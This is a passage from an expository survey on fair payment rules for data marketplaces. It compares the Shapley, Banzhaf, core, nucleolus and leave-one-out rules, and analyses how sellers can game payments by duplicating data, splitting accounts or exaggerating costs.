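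With 200 examples, the Banzhaf value puts nearly all its weight on pools of about 100, because most subsets are about that size. Beta Shapley with a high $\alpha$ puts most of its weight on much smaller pools. Which rule is better depends on the noise. Wang and Jia's margin covers the worst possible error of a given size, whereas Kwon and Zou's argument relies on the signal fading in large pools, as it did in their experiments.

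### Why a ranking can do without the total

Nobody has to distribute a model's accuracy. Both papers also note that doubling every value leaves the ranking unchanged, so the sum of the values isn't needed for ranking.

Neither reason applies when the values are payments. If a marketplace paid Banzhaf values to A, B and C, it would owe 97.5 after receiving 90. It could scale the payments down to 34.6, 34.6 and 20.8, but the scaled rule is no longer additive. If the marketplace keeps the second buyer's payment of 30 for C's table in a separate account, C receives $20.8+30=50.8$. If it merges the two accounts into one of 120, C receives 49.4, about 1,400 dollars less, and A and B receive the difference. The scaled rule satisfies the other three conditions but is not the Shapley value, so by Shapley's theorem it cannot be additive.

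Scaling up leave-one-out goes worse. C would receive the entire 90 for a table that earns nothing without somebody else's counts.

Ranking datasets by Shapley value can lead a buyer to choose a worse combination of data. If the buyer can afford only two of the three datasets and picks the two with the highest Shapley values, it buys A's and B's, which earn 60 together, whereas A's and C's would have earned 90. Tian and colleagues identify this as a reason why selecting the examples with the highest Data Shapley scores sometimes does no better than selecting at random. The score does not show what a dataset is good at, so the highest-ranked examples can include many duplicates. Ranking by the Banzhaf value, or by the version of Beta Shapley that favours small pools, would lead to the same choice here.

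### Leave-one-out as a cheap substitute

*Data-Sharing Markets* (Castro Fernandez, 2023) proposes a data market that uses something close to leave-one-out because of the Shapley value's cost. It considers organisations, such as banks, that might pool their records to detect fraud. A platform trains the joint model, charges the members for the improvement, covers its expenses and returns the rest according to what each member's data contributed. Castro Fernandez argues that only one coalition actually forms, yet with the Shapley value the members would have to pay for training models on all the hypothetical ones.

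His alternative trains one model on all the data and, for each member, another model without that member's data. Each test question that the full model answers correctly gives one unit of credit, split equally among the members whose individual removal would make the answer wrong. A member's share of the revenue is its share of the total credit. In his experiment with eight members, this method took 43 minutes, a sampling approximation of the Shapley value took 3.5 hours, and the exact Shapley value took 6 hours. He estimated that the exact calculation would take 10 days for twelve members. A consortium is worth forming only if it earns more than it costs, so cheaper accounting would let more of them form.

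The saving is small for eight banks training models of this size. He quotes 3.50 dollars an hour for a cloud machine that can train his models, so six hours cost 21 dollars and 43 minutes cost about 2.50. The saving would matter for large neural networks, where a single training run is expensive, or for consortia with many more members.

The leave-one-out rule can also give nothing to sellers whose data is redundant. Suppose the 90 in the running example comes from 90 test questions, of which 60 need only pedestrian counts and 30 need both the counts and C's table. Removing A or B alone changes no answer, because the other still supplies the counts. No seller gets credit for the 60 questions, and C receives all of the revenue because it alone gets credit for the other 30.

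Castro Fernandez defends leave-one-out on statistical grounds. He treats a member's contribution to the full pool as one random draw from its contributions to all pools, and uses a method for single observations to estimate that the draw is off by a factor of about ten at most. But the draw is not random, because leave-one-out always uses the largest pool, where overlapping data add least, so for A and B the error is systematic. He reports that leave-one-out comes close to the Shapley value for small consortia, which is plausible when every member holds something that the others lack.

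### Leave-one-out as the benchmark

*From Points to Coalitions* compares several rules for dividing the revenue from a model trained on five sellers' data. It splits 10,000 records from the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census data for predicting who has a high income, among sellers with different mixes of people. One rule is Data Shapley, estimated from random orders. Another is the paper's own method, HCDV, which groups similar records into clusters and divides the value from the top down.

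As "ground-truth marginals" they used the drop in accuracy when they removed one seller and retrained. That is leave-one-out.

| Seller | Accuracy lost without it (percentage points) | Share of the five losses | Data Shapley's share | HCDV's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 23.7% | 23% | 25% |
| 2 | 1.61 | 26.8% | 26% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 12.3% | 16% | 15% |
| 4 | 1.05 | 17.5% | 18% | 21% |
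| 5 | 1.18 | 19.7% | 17% | 22% |
| **Total** | **6.00** | **100%** | **100%** | **110%** |

The reported correlation with the benchmark is 0.94 for HCDV, 0.89 for Data Shapley and 0.77 for a version of the Shapley value calculated for groups, and HCDV is presented as the fairest. But the benchmark is leave-one-out, so paying in proportion to leave-one-out would have scored a perfect 1, with only six models to train. If leave-one-out is the right measure of fairness, there is no reason to calculate anything else, and if it isn't, a high correlation with it does not show that a division is fair. In the running example, the benchmark is 0, 0 and 30, and the Shapley payments of 35, 35 and 20 have a correlation of −1 with it.

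HCDV's shares add up to 110%, although the table's heading says that each row sums to 1, so a marketplace using them would overspend. The group version's printed shares have a correlation of about 0.93 with the losses, slightly above Data Shapley's 0.92, but the reported figure is 0.77. The experiment does show that for five sellers whose data overlap only partly, most methods give similar shares.

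### Sellers in a fixed order

Without symmetry, a marketplace can pay sellers differently even when their data have the same effect on $U$. The simplest way is the weighted Shapley value, which gives each seller a weight and splits each group's dividend among its members in proportion to their weights.

The weights do not work as one might expect. Give A a weight of 2 and B and C a weight of 1 each. A then receives

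$$60-40+20-15=25,$$

while B receives 47.5 and C receives 17.5. Doubling A's weight costs it 10, because A now bears two thirds of the −60 that corrects for its overlap with B. In terms of joining orders, a higher weight makes a seller more likely to come last, and a seller with replaceable data wants to come early. A marketplace that used weights to reward, say, sellers with properly documented consent could end up punishing them.

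An order of arrival is easier to interpret. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, sort the data into groups $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and average only over the orders in which every member of an earlier group comes before every member of a later one. Within a group, all orders are equally likely. A seller in group $S_k$ receives

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{S\subseteq S_k\setminus\{i\}}\binom{|S_k|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(E\cup S\cup\{i\})-U(E\cup S)\big],$$

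where $E$ contains everyone in the earlier groups. This is the Shapley formula applied to one group, with all the earlier data already in the pool. Each group as a whole receives exactly what it adds to the groups before it.

| Groups, in order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together (Shapley value) | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| A and B, then C | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C, then A and B | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| A and C, then B | 75 | 0 | 15 |
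| A, then B, then C | 60 | 0 | 30 |

Every row adds up to 90, gives nothing to a useless file and satisfies additivity. The 2024 paper also proves a uniqueness theorem. For any given order and weights, only one rule satisfies group rationality, linearity, the null player property and a modified version of symmetry. Each row can therefore be defended as the only fair division, given its order.

The argument for an order is strongest when some data derive from other data. Zheng and colleagues consider a firm that packages other people's data and adds modified copies. If the firm only duplicates the whole dataset, the Shapley value gives it half the money, since each copy is symmetric with its original. If the original data come first, the firm gets nothing for duplicates and is paid only for modifications that improve the model. Zheng and colleagues also propose this method for data that arrive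 over time, so that new sellers are paid for what their data add to the existing data.

In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend this to a whole production process, in which some parties supply raw data, others make synthetic data from it, and others provide services such as removing duplicates. They take the order from records of which step used which input. They argue that the Shapley value averages over some situations that cannot occur, such as synthetic data arriving before the data used to generate it. Their rule leaves these situations out, which also means fewer models to train. In their experiments, ignoring the order moved money from useful raw data and services to redundant derived data.

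The records do not always determine the sellers' order. If B derived its counts from A's, A must come before B, but C's place is undetermined. Putting A and C in one group and B in the next pays A, B and C 75, 0 and 15, while letting C arrive at any time pays them 70, 0 and 20. The 2025 paper gives a way to report how much the payments vary when the evidence fits several structures, but a marketplace still has to pay each seller one amount.

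The ordered rule has a more serious difficulty when the steps depend on each other. Suppose a hospital's raw records are unusable until a contractor cleans them, and the cleaned records earn 90. The hospital comes first and its records earn nothing alone, so it receives 0 and the contractor receives 90. The Shapley value would give them 45 each. When two inputs are both indispensable, the ordered rule gives all the gain from combining them to the later one. It is therefore better suited to derived data that repeat the original than to services that make the original usable.

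### Payments that no group would walk away from

The *core* is the set of divisions that leave no coalition with less than it could earn by itself:

$$\sum_{i\in N}x_i=U(N),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge U(S)\ \text{ for every coalition } S.$$

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, argue that the core suits data markets better than the Shapley value, because scores used as payments in a competitive market should not give any group of sellers a reason to leave. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) describes a core payment as what a buyer must pay to keep the data available.

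Seller A holds labels, sellers B and C hold interchangeable images, and a model that earns 1 needs the labels and either set of images. In the core, A and B must together receive at least 1, because they could earn that without C, so C gets nothing. B gets nothing by the same reasoning, so the only core allocation gives A everything. The Shapley value gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each, as in Shapley's glove game, so A and B together receive 5/6 although they could earn 1 without C.

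In the core, B and C receive the competitive price, which is nothing. If either asks for a payment, A can turn to the other. This may be bad for a data market, since B and C would have no reason to collect images. *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets* (Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury, 2026) addresses a similar problem that doesn't involve the core. A marketplace that maximises revenue may serve a buyer with only one of several equally good datasets, and then the owners of the others receive nothing. The paper proposes guaranteeing each seller a minimum payment and maximising revenue subject to that. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard even when all the minimums are equal, but the paper gives a fast approximation for data with diminishing returns.

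The core is empty in the running example, meaning that however the marketplace divides the revenue, some seller or group of sellers could earn more elsewhere. A and C can earn the full 90 without B, so B can receive at most 0. B and C can also earn 90 without A, so A can receive at most 0, but A can earn 60 alone.

Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, study how to pay the creators of web pages that a chatbot uses to answer a question, and note that the core is usually empty. If an answer is simply right or wrong, the core is non-empty only when some creator has a veto, meaning that no right answer is possible without that creator's page. A has such a veto in the labels case. In a data market, the core is also empty if the sellers' stand-alone earnings add up to more than the pool earns, because no seller would accept less than they could earn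 alone. This always happens with two sellers who have the same data, and generally with sellers whose data overlap heavily, as one expects in machine learning.

Yan and Procaccia, like Harris and colleagues, therefore use the *least core*. It allows every coalition to fall short by up to $e$, and makes $e$ as small as possible:

$$\min e\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}x_i=U(N),\quad \sum_{i\in S}x_i+e\ge U(S)\ \text{ for every } S.$$

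In the running example, A can receive at most $e$ because B and C jointly earn 90, and must receive at least $60-e$ because A earns 60 alone. So $e$ is at least 30, and at 30 the only solution is 30 each. The least core matches equal division here by coincidence; in the labels case it still gives A everything.

The least core is only modestly more stable than the Shapley value. Together, A and C could earn 35 more by leaving under the Shapley value and 30 more under the least core. However, A's gain from leaving alone rises from 25 to 30. When the core is empty, the least core spreads the incentive to leave more evenly, but some sellers can still earn more by leaving.

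### What the least core gives up

The least core often contains many divisions, so Yan and Procaccia choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the *egalitarian least core*. It satisfies group rationality, symmetry and the null player property but not additivity.

Luce and Raiffa's example shows that the egalitarian least core is not additive. One buyer pays 1 for the data of P and Q, and another pays 1 for the data of Q and R. If the marketplace divides each payment separately, the egalitarian least core gives P, Q and R ½, 1 and ½, as the Shapley value does. If it pools the payments, each seller gets ⅔, since any pair then receives 4/3 and could earn at most 1 alone. Pooling can thus lower Q's share by ⅓.

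Yan and Procaccia reply that additivity is unnecessary, because one can define the game on the whole test from the start instead of adding up values for separate test questions. This works for a single test, but not for a marketplace where buyers arrive one after another, because sellers expect to be paid before the last buyer arrives.

They also point to laboratory studies, summarised by Williams in 1988, in which the core predicted how people divide money in market settings and the Shapley value had weaker support. These studies give a reason to expect sellers with good outside options to complain about Shapley payments, though how people bargain is not the same as what they consider fair.

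Several groups have compared the least core with the Shapley value by removing training examples in order of value and retraining. Yan and Procaccia found that the least core did well against the Shapley value when there was little computing power for estimating either. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the experiments and concluded that the estimated least core is difficult to apply because it is sensitive to features of the learning problem. In *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, the least core picked out the more important examples on some datasets, but the Shapley value did so on a set of chatbot comparisons. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026) uses a newer way to compute the egalitarian least core and reports that this rule beat the Shapley value in nearly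 all comparisons.

These experiments test rankings, so they are evidence about which rule identifies useful data. They don't test the argument for the core, which is that sellers would stay, because no seller in them can leave.

### When the Shapley value lies in the core

The two rules agree when a game is *convex*, meaning that a seller adds at least as much to a larger pool as to a smaller one inside it. Shapley showed in *Cores of convex games* (1971) that a convex game always has a core, and that the Shapley value lies at the centre of gravity of the core's corner points.

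When $U$ is convex, the Shapley value is in the core. In any order of joining, when a member of a coalition $S$ joins, the pool contains all the members of $S$ who came before it, and perhaps other sellers. By convexity, the member adds at least as much as it would have added to those earlier members of $S$ alone. Summed over $S$, these lower bounds come to exactly $U(S)$, so the coalition collects at least $U(S)$ in every order, and therefore on average.

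Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for the Shapley value to lie in the core. Suppose one dataset earns nothing, any two earn 40 and all three earn 60. The game is not convex, because the second seller adds 40 and the third adds only 20. The Shapley value pays each seller 20, so any two receive the 40 they could earn on their own, and nobody gains by leaving. If any two datasets earned 41 and all three still earned 60, the core would be empty.

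In a data market, convexity means that the datasets complement each other. For example, one company may have customers' purchases and another their locations, with neither dataset much use alone. When competing sellers have similar records, each instead adds less as the pool grows. The Shapley value is therefore most stable when sellers need each other and least stable when they compete.

### Chemical-safety data under REACH

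The EU's REACH regulation on chemicals, in force since 2007, gave economists a reason to compare these rules for data in particular. Under REACH, a company may not sell more than one ton of a chemical a year in the EU without registering safety data on it. Companies registering the same substance must share their data, partly to avoid repeating tests on animals, and must set the compensation in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way".

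Béal and Deschamps (2014), in *On compensation schemes for data sharing within the european REACH legislation*, model this as a *data game*. Each test result $k$ would cost $c_k$ to replicate, and a coalition's cost is the total for the results that its members lack. Compensation only moves money between the companies, so it adds up to zero. With $n$ companies, of which $o_k$ own result $k$, the Shapley value makes company $i$ pay

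$$\sum_{k}\frac{c_k}{n}-\sum_{k\text{ owned by }i}\frac{c_k}{o_k},$$

where a negative number means that it receives money. In effect, everyone pays an equal share of each result's cost into a fund, and the result's owners split that money.

Another rule is the *nucleolus*, which makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It lies in the core whenever there is one, and data games always have one. In these games, its formula is the same as the Shapley value's, except that it counts only results with a single owner.

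Suppose A and B both own a result that costs 90 to replicate, and C alone owns one that costs 30.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, for the shared result | receives 15 | receives 15 | pays 30 |
| Nucleolus, for the shared result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either rule, for C's result | pays 10 | pays 10 | receives 20 |
| **Shapley value, in total** | **receives 5** | **receives 5** | **pays 10** |
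| **Nucleolus, in total** | **pays 10** | **pays 10** | **receives 20** |

The rules disagree even about who should pay whom. Béal and Deschamps trace the disagreement to conditions that a judge or arbitrator could understand:

| Condition | Core rules | Nucleolus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation adds up to zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiating results separately or together makes no difference (*pooling*) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
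| Companies with the same data get the same | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody gets more than its best contribution or less than its worst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If every result has one owner, all give up the same amount from their best case | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Removing a result with several owners changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| A result's price to those who lack it doesn't depend on how many own it | Not always | No | Yes |

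The core column covers rules that satisfy pooling and always choose a division in the core.

The dispute is over the conditions in the last two rows. The argument for the nucleolus is that two owners of the same result would undercut each other until the price reached zero, and EU competition law forbids them to agree on a price. The argument for the Shapley value is that a company without the data benefits just as much from getting them whether one firm or two did the tests. Béal and Deschamps show that only one rule satisfies both of these conditions and the first three, and under that rule nobody ever pays anything.

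On this class of games, the nucleolus also satisfies all four of Shapley's conditions. When A and B own a result, they are symmetric and nobody is null, so the conditions require only that C pay them equal amounts. Any price from zero upwards is consistent with that. This does not contradict the uniqueness theorem, which relies on games outside this class that no set of test results can produce.

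## Can sellers raise their pay by copying data, splitting accounts or misstating costs?

All the rules so far take the list of sellers and their data as given. But a marketplace sees only accounts and uploaded files, and sellers who know how it pays can change both. They can also exaggerate what their data cost them.

### Uploading the same data twice

Suppose A opens a second account and uploads its pedestrian counts again. The model stays the same and the buyer still pays 90, but the marketplace now applies the Shapley formula to four accounts. Three of them hold interchangeable counts, so each gets 20 of the 60 that counts earn by themselves. C collects the other 30 for its table unless it joins before all three, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so C gets 22.5 on average. The three count accounts share the remaining 7.5. Each of the four accounts therefore gets 22.5, and A receives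 45 from its two.

| | A, all accounts | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 35 | 35 | 20 |
| A adds one copy | 45 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| A adds nine copies | 56.8 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| A and B add one copy each | 33 | 33 | 24 |

As A adds copies, its total approaches 60, which is what its counts would earn alone, and B's pay approaches zero. B's best reply is to copy too. A and B then earn 33 each, less than if neither had copied, and C gains 4 without doing anything. Both still have a reason to copy, because A earns more with a copy than without one whether B copies (33 instead of 22.5) or not (45 instead of 35), and the same holds for B.

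Symmetry and group rationality together cause the problem. A's copy adds to every coalition exactly what B's data add, so symmetry gives all three count accounts the same pay. Group rationality fixes the total at 90, so the new account's pay has to come from the others. In a simpler case from Agarwal and colleagues, two sellers with identical data get ½ each. If one registers a copy, each account gets ⅓, so the copier gets ⅔.

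This argument uses neither additivity nor the null player property. Equal division and the egalitarian least core also satisfy symmetry and group rationality, so copying raises a seller's pay under those rules too. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if accounts are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the whole revenue and guarantee that sellers never gain by copying.

### Docking the pay of similar data

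Agarwal and colleagues give up group rationality. The marketplace measures how similar each pair of datasets is, on a scale where 1 means identical, for instance by the angle between two columns of numbers. It then reduces each seller's Shapley value $\phi_i$ according to how much the seller's data $X_i$ resemble everyone else's:

$$\psi_i=\phi_i\,\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\text{sim}(X_i,X_j)\Big).$$

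The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The guarantee uses $\lambda=\ln 2$, so each exact duplicate in the pool halves a seller's pay. With two identical sellers, each gets ¼ instead of ½. If one of them adds a copy, each of the three accounts has a Shapley value of ⅓, which the formula halves twice to 1/12. The copier's two accounts then get ⅙ in total, less than the ¼ the seller would get without copying.

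Honest sellers bear the cost even when no one copies data. Suppose A's and B's counts are identical and C's table resembles neither. A, B and C then receive 17.5, 17.5 and 20, and 35 of the buyer's 90 goes to no seller.

A milder penalty would not solve this. Agarwal and colleagues show that a penalty $f$, applied to the sum $x$ of a seller's similarities, prevents profitable copying if and only if

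$$(c+1)\,f(x+c)\le f(x)$$

for every number of copies $c$. With $x=0$ and $c=1$, this means $f(1)\le f(0)/2$. A seller whose data match one other seller's must therefore lose at least half of what it would get if the penalty found no resemblance.

A seller can also copy data to hurt a competitor. Under the penalty, A's copy reduces A's pay from 17.5 to 11.25 and B's from 17.5 to 5.6. A might accept the smaller payment if it drives B out of the market.

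Agarwal and colleagues state that the penalised payments keep symmetry, the null player property and additivity. However, symmetry holds only in a weaker sense. If A and B have the same effect on revenue but A's file looks more like C's than B's does, A receives less than B.

### Rules under which copies earn nothing extra

A marketplace can also discourage copying without comparing files. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a copy adds nothing to a pool that already contains the original. An account then earns money only if it joins before its owner's other accounts. The owner's total is still a weighted average of what its data add to pools of other sellers, but copying changes the weights.

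A seller's Shapley value is a weighted average of what their data add to pools of different sizes, with weights that sum to 1. Copying data into extra accounts shifts the weights towards small pools, because only the first of the seller's accounts to join adds value, and the first of several tends to join early. In one example, a seller's data add 3 to an empty pool, 2 on average to a pool of one other seller, and 1 to a pool of two. Before copying, each pool size has a weight of ⅓ and the seller gets 2. After one copy, the weights are ½, ⅓ and ⅙, and the seller gets 2⅓ in total.

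Han and colleagues prove that in *submodular* games, where data add less to a larger pool, copying never lowers a seller's Shapley payment, and each further copy brings a smaller gain than the last. Copying can lower the payment when sellers need each other. If B left and the buyer paid only for counts matched to shops, A and C would each get half the money. If A then added a copy, its two accounts would together get only a third, because either could replace the other while C remained indispensable.

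The Banzhaf value, which gives every pool the same weight, removes the gain from copying. After $k$ copies, the owner's total pay is $(k+1)/2^k$ times the original, so one copy changes nothing and a second cuts it by a quarter. Under leave-one-out, a single copy reduces the owner's pay to zero, because removing either account no longer lowers the model's value. Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which lowers the Shapley weights on small pools. It keeps symmetry, the null player property and additivity, but pays out less than the total revenue.

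The next table shows what each rule pays in the running example before and after A adds one copy.

| Rule | A, all accounts | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 35 → 45 | 35 → 22.5 | 20 → 22.5 | 90 → 90 |
| Similarity penalty | 17.5 → 11.3 | 17.5 → 5.6 | 20 → 22.5 | 55 → 39.4 |
| Banzhaf value | 37.5 → 37.5 | 37.5 → 18.8 | 22.5 → 26.3 | 97.5 → 82.5 |
| Robust Shapley value | 25 → 25 | 25 → 12.5 | 20 → 22.5 | 70 → 60 |
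| Leave-one-out | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 |

Han and colleagues call a rule robust if a seller can't raise its own total pay by copying its data, and every rule except the Shapley value meets that definition. The definition doesn't cover losses to other sellers. When A copies its data under the Banzhaf or Robust Shapley value, B loses half its pay although A gains nothing.

A seller could disguise its copies by adding a little noise to them. If each noisy copy adds at most $\varepsilon$ to a pool that already contains another version, the seller earns at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$ more than it would with exact copies. This bound holds whether or not the marketplace detects the copies.

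### Charging every copy for a model

In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) keep group rationality by making every seller also a buyer. Hospitals, for example, might pool patient data because each wants a better cancer model. Each hospital pays for the improvement over the model it could train on its own data. The market shares out all the money by the Shapley value of a utility function that adds the pooled model's score to the improvements that the coalition's members get from it.

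Suppose two hospitals can each train a model that scores 40 on their own data, or one that scores 90 on their combined data, and each pays 1 for every point it gains by combining. Each pays 50 and gets 50 back. If one hospital registers a copy of its data as a third participant, the copy also owes 50, for a model the hospital already has. That hospital now pays 100 and gets back 68.75, so it loses 31.25 to the honest hospital.

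The proof that copying never raises a seller's pay assumes that copies don't change the model, that adding data never makes it worse, and that each dataset adds at least as much to a larger pool as to a smaller one. The last assumption is so strong that ordinary Shapley payments would already discourage copying, as in the sale that needs both A's counts and C's table.

Their experiment is more informative because the parties' data overlap. One party held handwritten 0s and 8s, and another held 2s and 8s and registered up to four copies of itself. With accuracy as the utility function, the copier's combined share grew with each copy, but with the special function the two parties' shares stayed equal. In a separate test with ten parties, adding up to 50 copies of one party's images reduced the model's overall accuracy only slightly, so the assumption that copies leave the model unchanged is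 a reasonable approximation.

This remedy works only for sellers who want the model. A shop that sells foot-traffic counts to a logistics company has no use for a demand forecast, and would probably stop selling its data if the market required it to buy one.

### One dataset under several names

A seller can also raise its pay by dividing its data among several accounts, without copying anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example with two sellers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each gets ½. If one seller splits its data between two accounts and both parts are essential, the three accounts get ⅓ each, so that seller gets ⅔. With $n$ indispensable sellers, one who splits into $k$ indispensable accounts multiplies its pay by $nk/(n+k-1)$. If one of ten sellers does this with ten accounts, its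 share rises from 10% to about 53%.

From this example they prove that no payment rule can have both of the following properties, even if more data never hurts and every coalition earns either 0 or 1:

1. Every account receives exactly its Shapley value in the game among accounts.
2. No owner can ever earn more by replacing one account with several.

The first property already determines every payment, so the theorem amounts to a counterexample to one rule. The same counterexample applies to any rule that satisfies symmetry and group rationality, because it requires only that indispensable accounts be paid equally and that the total stay at 1.

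Under the Banzhaf value, splitting does not raise the seller's total, which stays at ½ with two accounts and falls with three or more. However, the payments then no longer add up to the revenue. If the marketplace scales them up to pay out everything, the splitter's two accounts and the other seller's single account each get ⅓, so splitting is profitable again.

Whether copying or splitting pays depends on what the seller has. In the running example, A can be replaced and C cannot.

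| Manipulation | Seller's Shapley pay before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A uploads its counts twice | 35 | 45 |
| A splits its counts into two parts that are useless apart | 35 | 25 |
| C uploads its table twice | 20 | 15 |
| C splits its table into two parts that are useless apart | 20 | 25 |

A seller who does not know how its data relate to other sellers' data could choose a trick that doesn't raise its pay. This uncertainty offers some protection, but only until the seller has seen payments from a few sales.

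Charging a fee for each account would also discourage splitting. If two indispensable sellers share 90, one of them gains 15 by opening a second account, 7.5 more by opening a third and 4.5 more by opening a fourth. The fee would have to be at least 15, a sixth of the revenue, to stop the first split, and a fee that high would also keep out small honest sellers.

### Paying clusters instead of accounts

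Burnat and Davidson propose grouping the uploaded data before calculating payments. The marketplace looks for evidence that two items have the same origin, such as matching file fingerprints, near-identical content, licence records or linked accounts. It puts matching items into a *cluster*, keeps one representative version, and calculates Shapley or other values, treating each cluster as one player. It then divides each cluster's money among its accounts.

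They prove that a seller gains nothing from false names under two conditions. The manipulation must leave the clusters and their representative data unchanged, and the seller's accounts must together receive the same share of each cluster as its single account did. When the conditions fail, they bound the possible gain by four quantities:

- the extra share that the seller obtains inside existing clusters;
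- the value of the items that escape into new clusters;
- the change in the value of the existing clusters;
- the error in estimating all these values.

In the running example, the payments depend on whether the marketplace knows who owns each copy. If it knows that A owns both copies, it can treat them as one player and pay A, B and C 35, 35 and 20 again. If it sees only three identical files, it may put B's counts in the same cluster. The game then has two players, counts and table, whose Shapley values are 75 and 15. Splitting the 75 equally among the three accounts gives A 50 and B 25, so A still gains by copying, and C loses 5 because the marketplace now treats A and B as a single supplier. The marketplace can't tell from the files alone whether three identical uploads come from two owners or three.

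Burnat and Davidson tested this idea by simulating eight sellers, one of whom cheats, with 60 training examples each. The table shows the cheater's pay as a multiple of what it would earn by being honest.

| Manipulation | Shapley value, by account | Banzhaf value, by account | Shapley value, by cluster (similar examples) | Shapley value, by cluster (owners known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates spread over extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
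| Data split among three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Clustering by similarity stops copying but not splitting, because the cheater's accounts have no examples in common. To stop splitting, a marketplace has to know who owns each account. It usually finds out by checking identities, which reduces the sellers' privacy somewhat.

The gain from splitting is surprisingly large, given that no single seller's data were indispensable. One likely reason is that a model learns most from its first few examples, so the account that joins first is paid a lot, and a seller with three accounts has a better chance of being first than a seller with one.

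The similarity threshold also needs careful tuning. In tests on photographs, the defence worked when the marketplace required a similarity of at least 0.90 before linking two examples. On news texts it worked only at 0.90 or below, and at stricter settings the cheater's pay rose to as much as 1.78 times its honest pay. If the threshold is too loose, the marketplace merges honest sellers with one another. In the simulation, splitting was more profitable with a threshold of 0.85 than with no clusters (1.84 against 1.60).

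Burnat and Davidson's method makes clustering a practical defence against copies by predicting a safe range from the data before the market opens. On a set of photographs not used to develop the method, it predicted a range starting at 0.78, and the defence worked from 0.80 up.

### Sellers who exaggerate their costs

The Shapley value does not account for sellers' costs, and reimbursing those costs before dividing the remaining revenue gives sellers a reason to overstate them. If A claims 10 more than it spent, it receives an extra 10 in reimbursement and loses 35/90 of that, about 4, from its share of the remaining revenue, for a net gain of about 6.

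Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, show that sellers can gain by overstating their costs even when the marketplace doesn't reimburse those costs. In their model, the marketplace uses sellers' reported costs to decide how much data to take from each, and pays them by Shapley value or leave-one-out. A seller who reports a higher cost supplies less data. A small reduction from the amount it would supply under an honest report loses the seller nothing, because the value of its last bit of data equals the cost of supplying it. The marketplace makes up for the reduction by changing how much it takes from other sellers. Under leave-one-out, the seller's pay depends on the performance of the whole model, so the seller can also profit from that change.

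In a simulation with one buyer and three sellers, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under the Shapley value. Under the Shapley value, the false report raised the sum of the buyer's error and the sellers' costs by about 8%.

Fan and colleagues prove their claim for leave-one-out. For the Shapley value, they only remark that a seller's profit depends on its report, but this is also true under the truthful payments they recommend. The simulation is therefore better evidence against the Shapley value than the remark.

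### What truthful payments look like

Fan and colleagues adapt two classic payment rules from auction theory. The Myerson payment to seller $j$, who reports a cost of $\hat c_j$ per unit, is

$$p_j=\hat c_j\,f_j(\hat c_j)+\int_{\hat c_j}^{\infty}f_j(u)\,du,$$

where $f_j(u)$ is the amount the marketplace would take from the seller at a reported cost of $u$. The first term covers the reported cost. The integral is a bonus for all the higher costs at which the marketplace would still have bought something. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment is the amount by which a seller's presence improves the outcome for everyone else.

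When the marketplace takes or leaves a whole dataset, both rules pay each chosen seller the highest cost at which it would still have taken their data. Suppose A's data cost 30, B's cost 2 and C's cost nothing. The best choice is to take only B's and C's data, which earn 90 at a cost of 2. The marketplace would keep B's data until their cost reached 30, when A's would be just as good, so B gets 30. C's data add 30, so C gets 30 too.

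| | A | B | C | Kept by the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley payment | 35 | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| Profit after costs | 5 | 33 | 20 | 0 |
| VCG payment | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Profit after costs | 0 | 28 | 30 | 30 |

B can't gain by lying about its cost, because any report below 30 brings the same payment and any report above 30 loses the sale. The marketplace also avoids spending 30 on counts it doesn't need, so the participants gain 88 in total instead of 58. But the payments violate group rationality, because the sellers no longer receive the whole 90, and symmetry, because A gets nothing although its data are as useful as B's.

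The Myerson payment is the lowest that makes it best for sellers to report their costs honestly and never leaves a seller with a loss. Fan and colleagues prove that the two rules coincide when the marketplace can freely choose how much to take from everyone. They also show how to charge buyers no more than the buyers gain, as long as data overlap.

When sellers need each other, their total payments can exceed the model's value. If B left and the buyer paid 90 only for A's and C's data together, A would get 90 and C would get 60, a total of 150 for a model worth 90. If A then divided its counts between two indispensable accounts with a cost of 15 each, each account would get 75, for a total of 150 instead of 90. A rule that makes sellers report their costs honestly can thus give them a much stronger reason to split their accounts.

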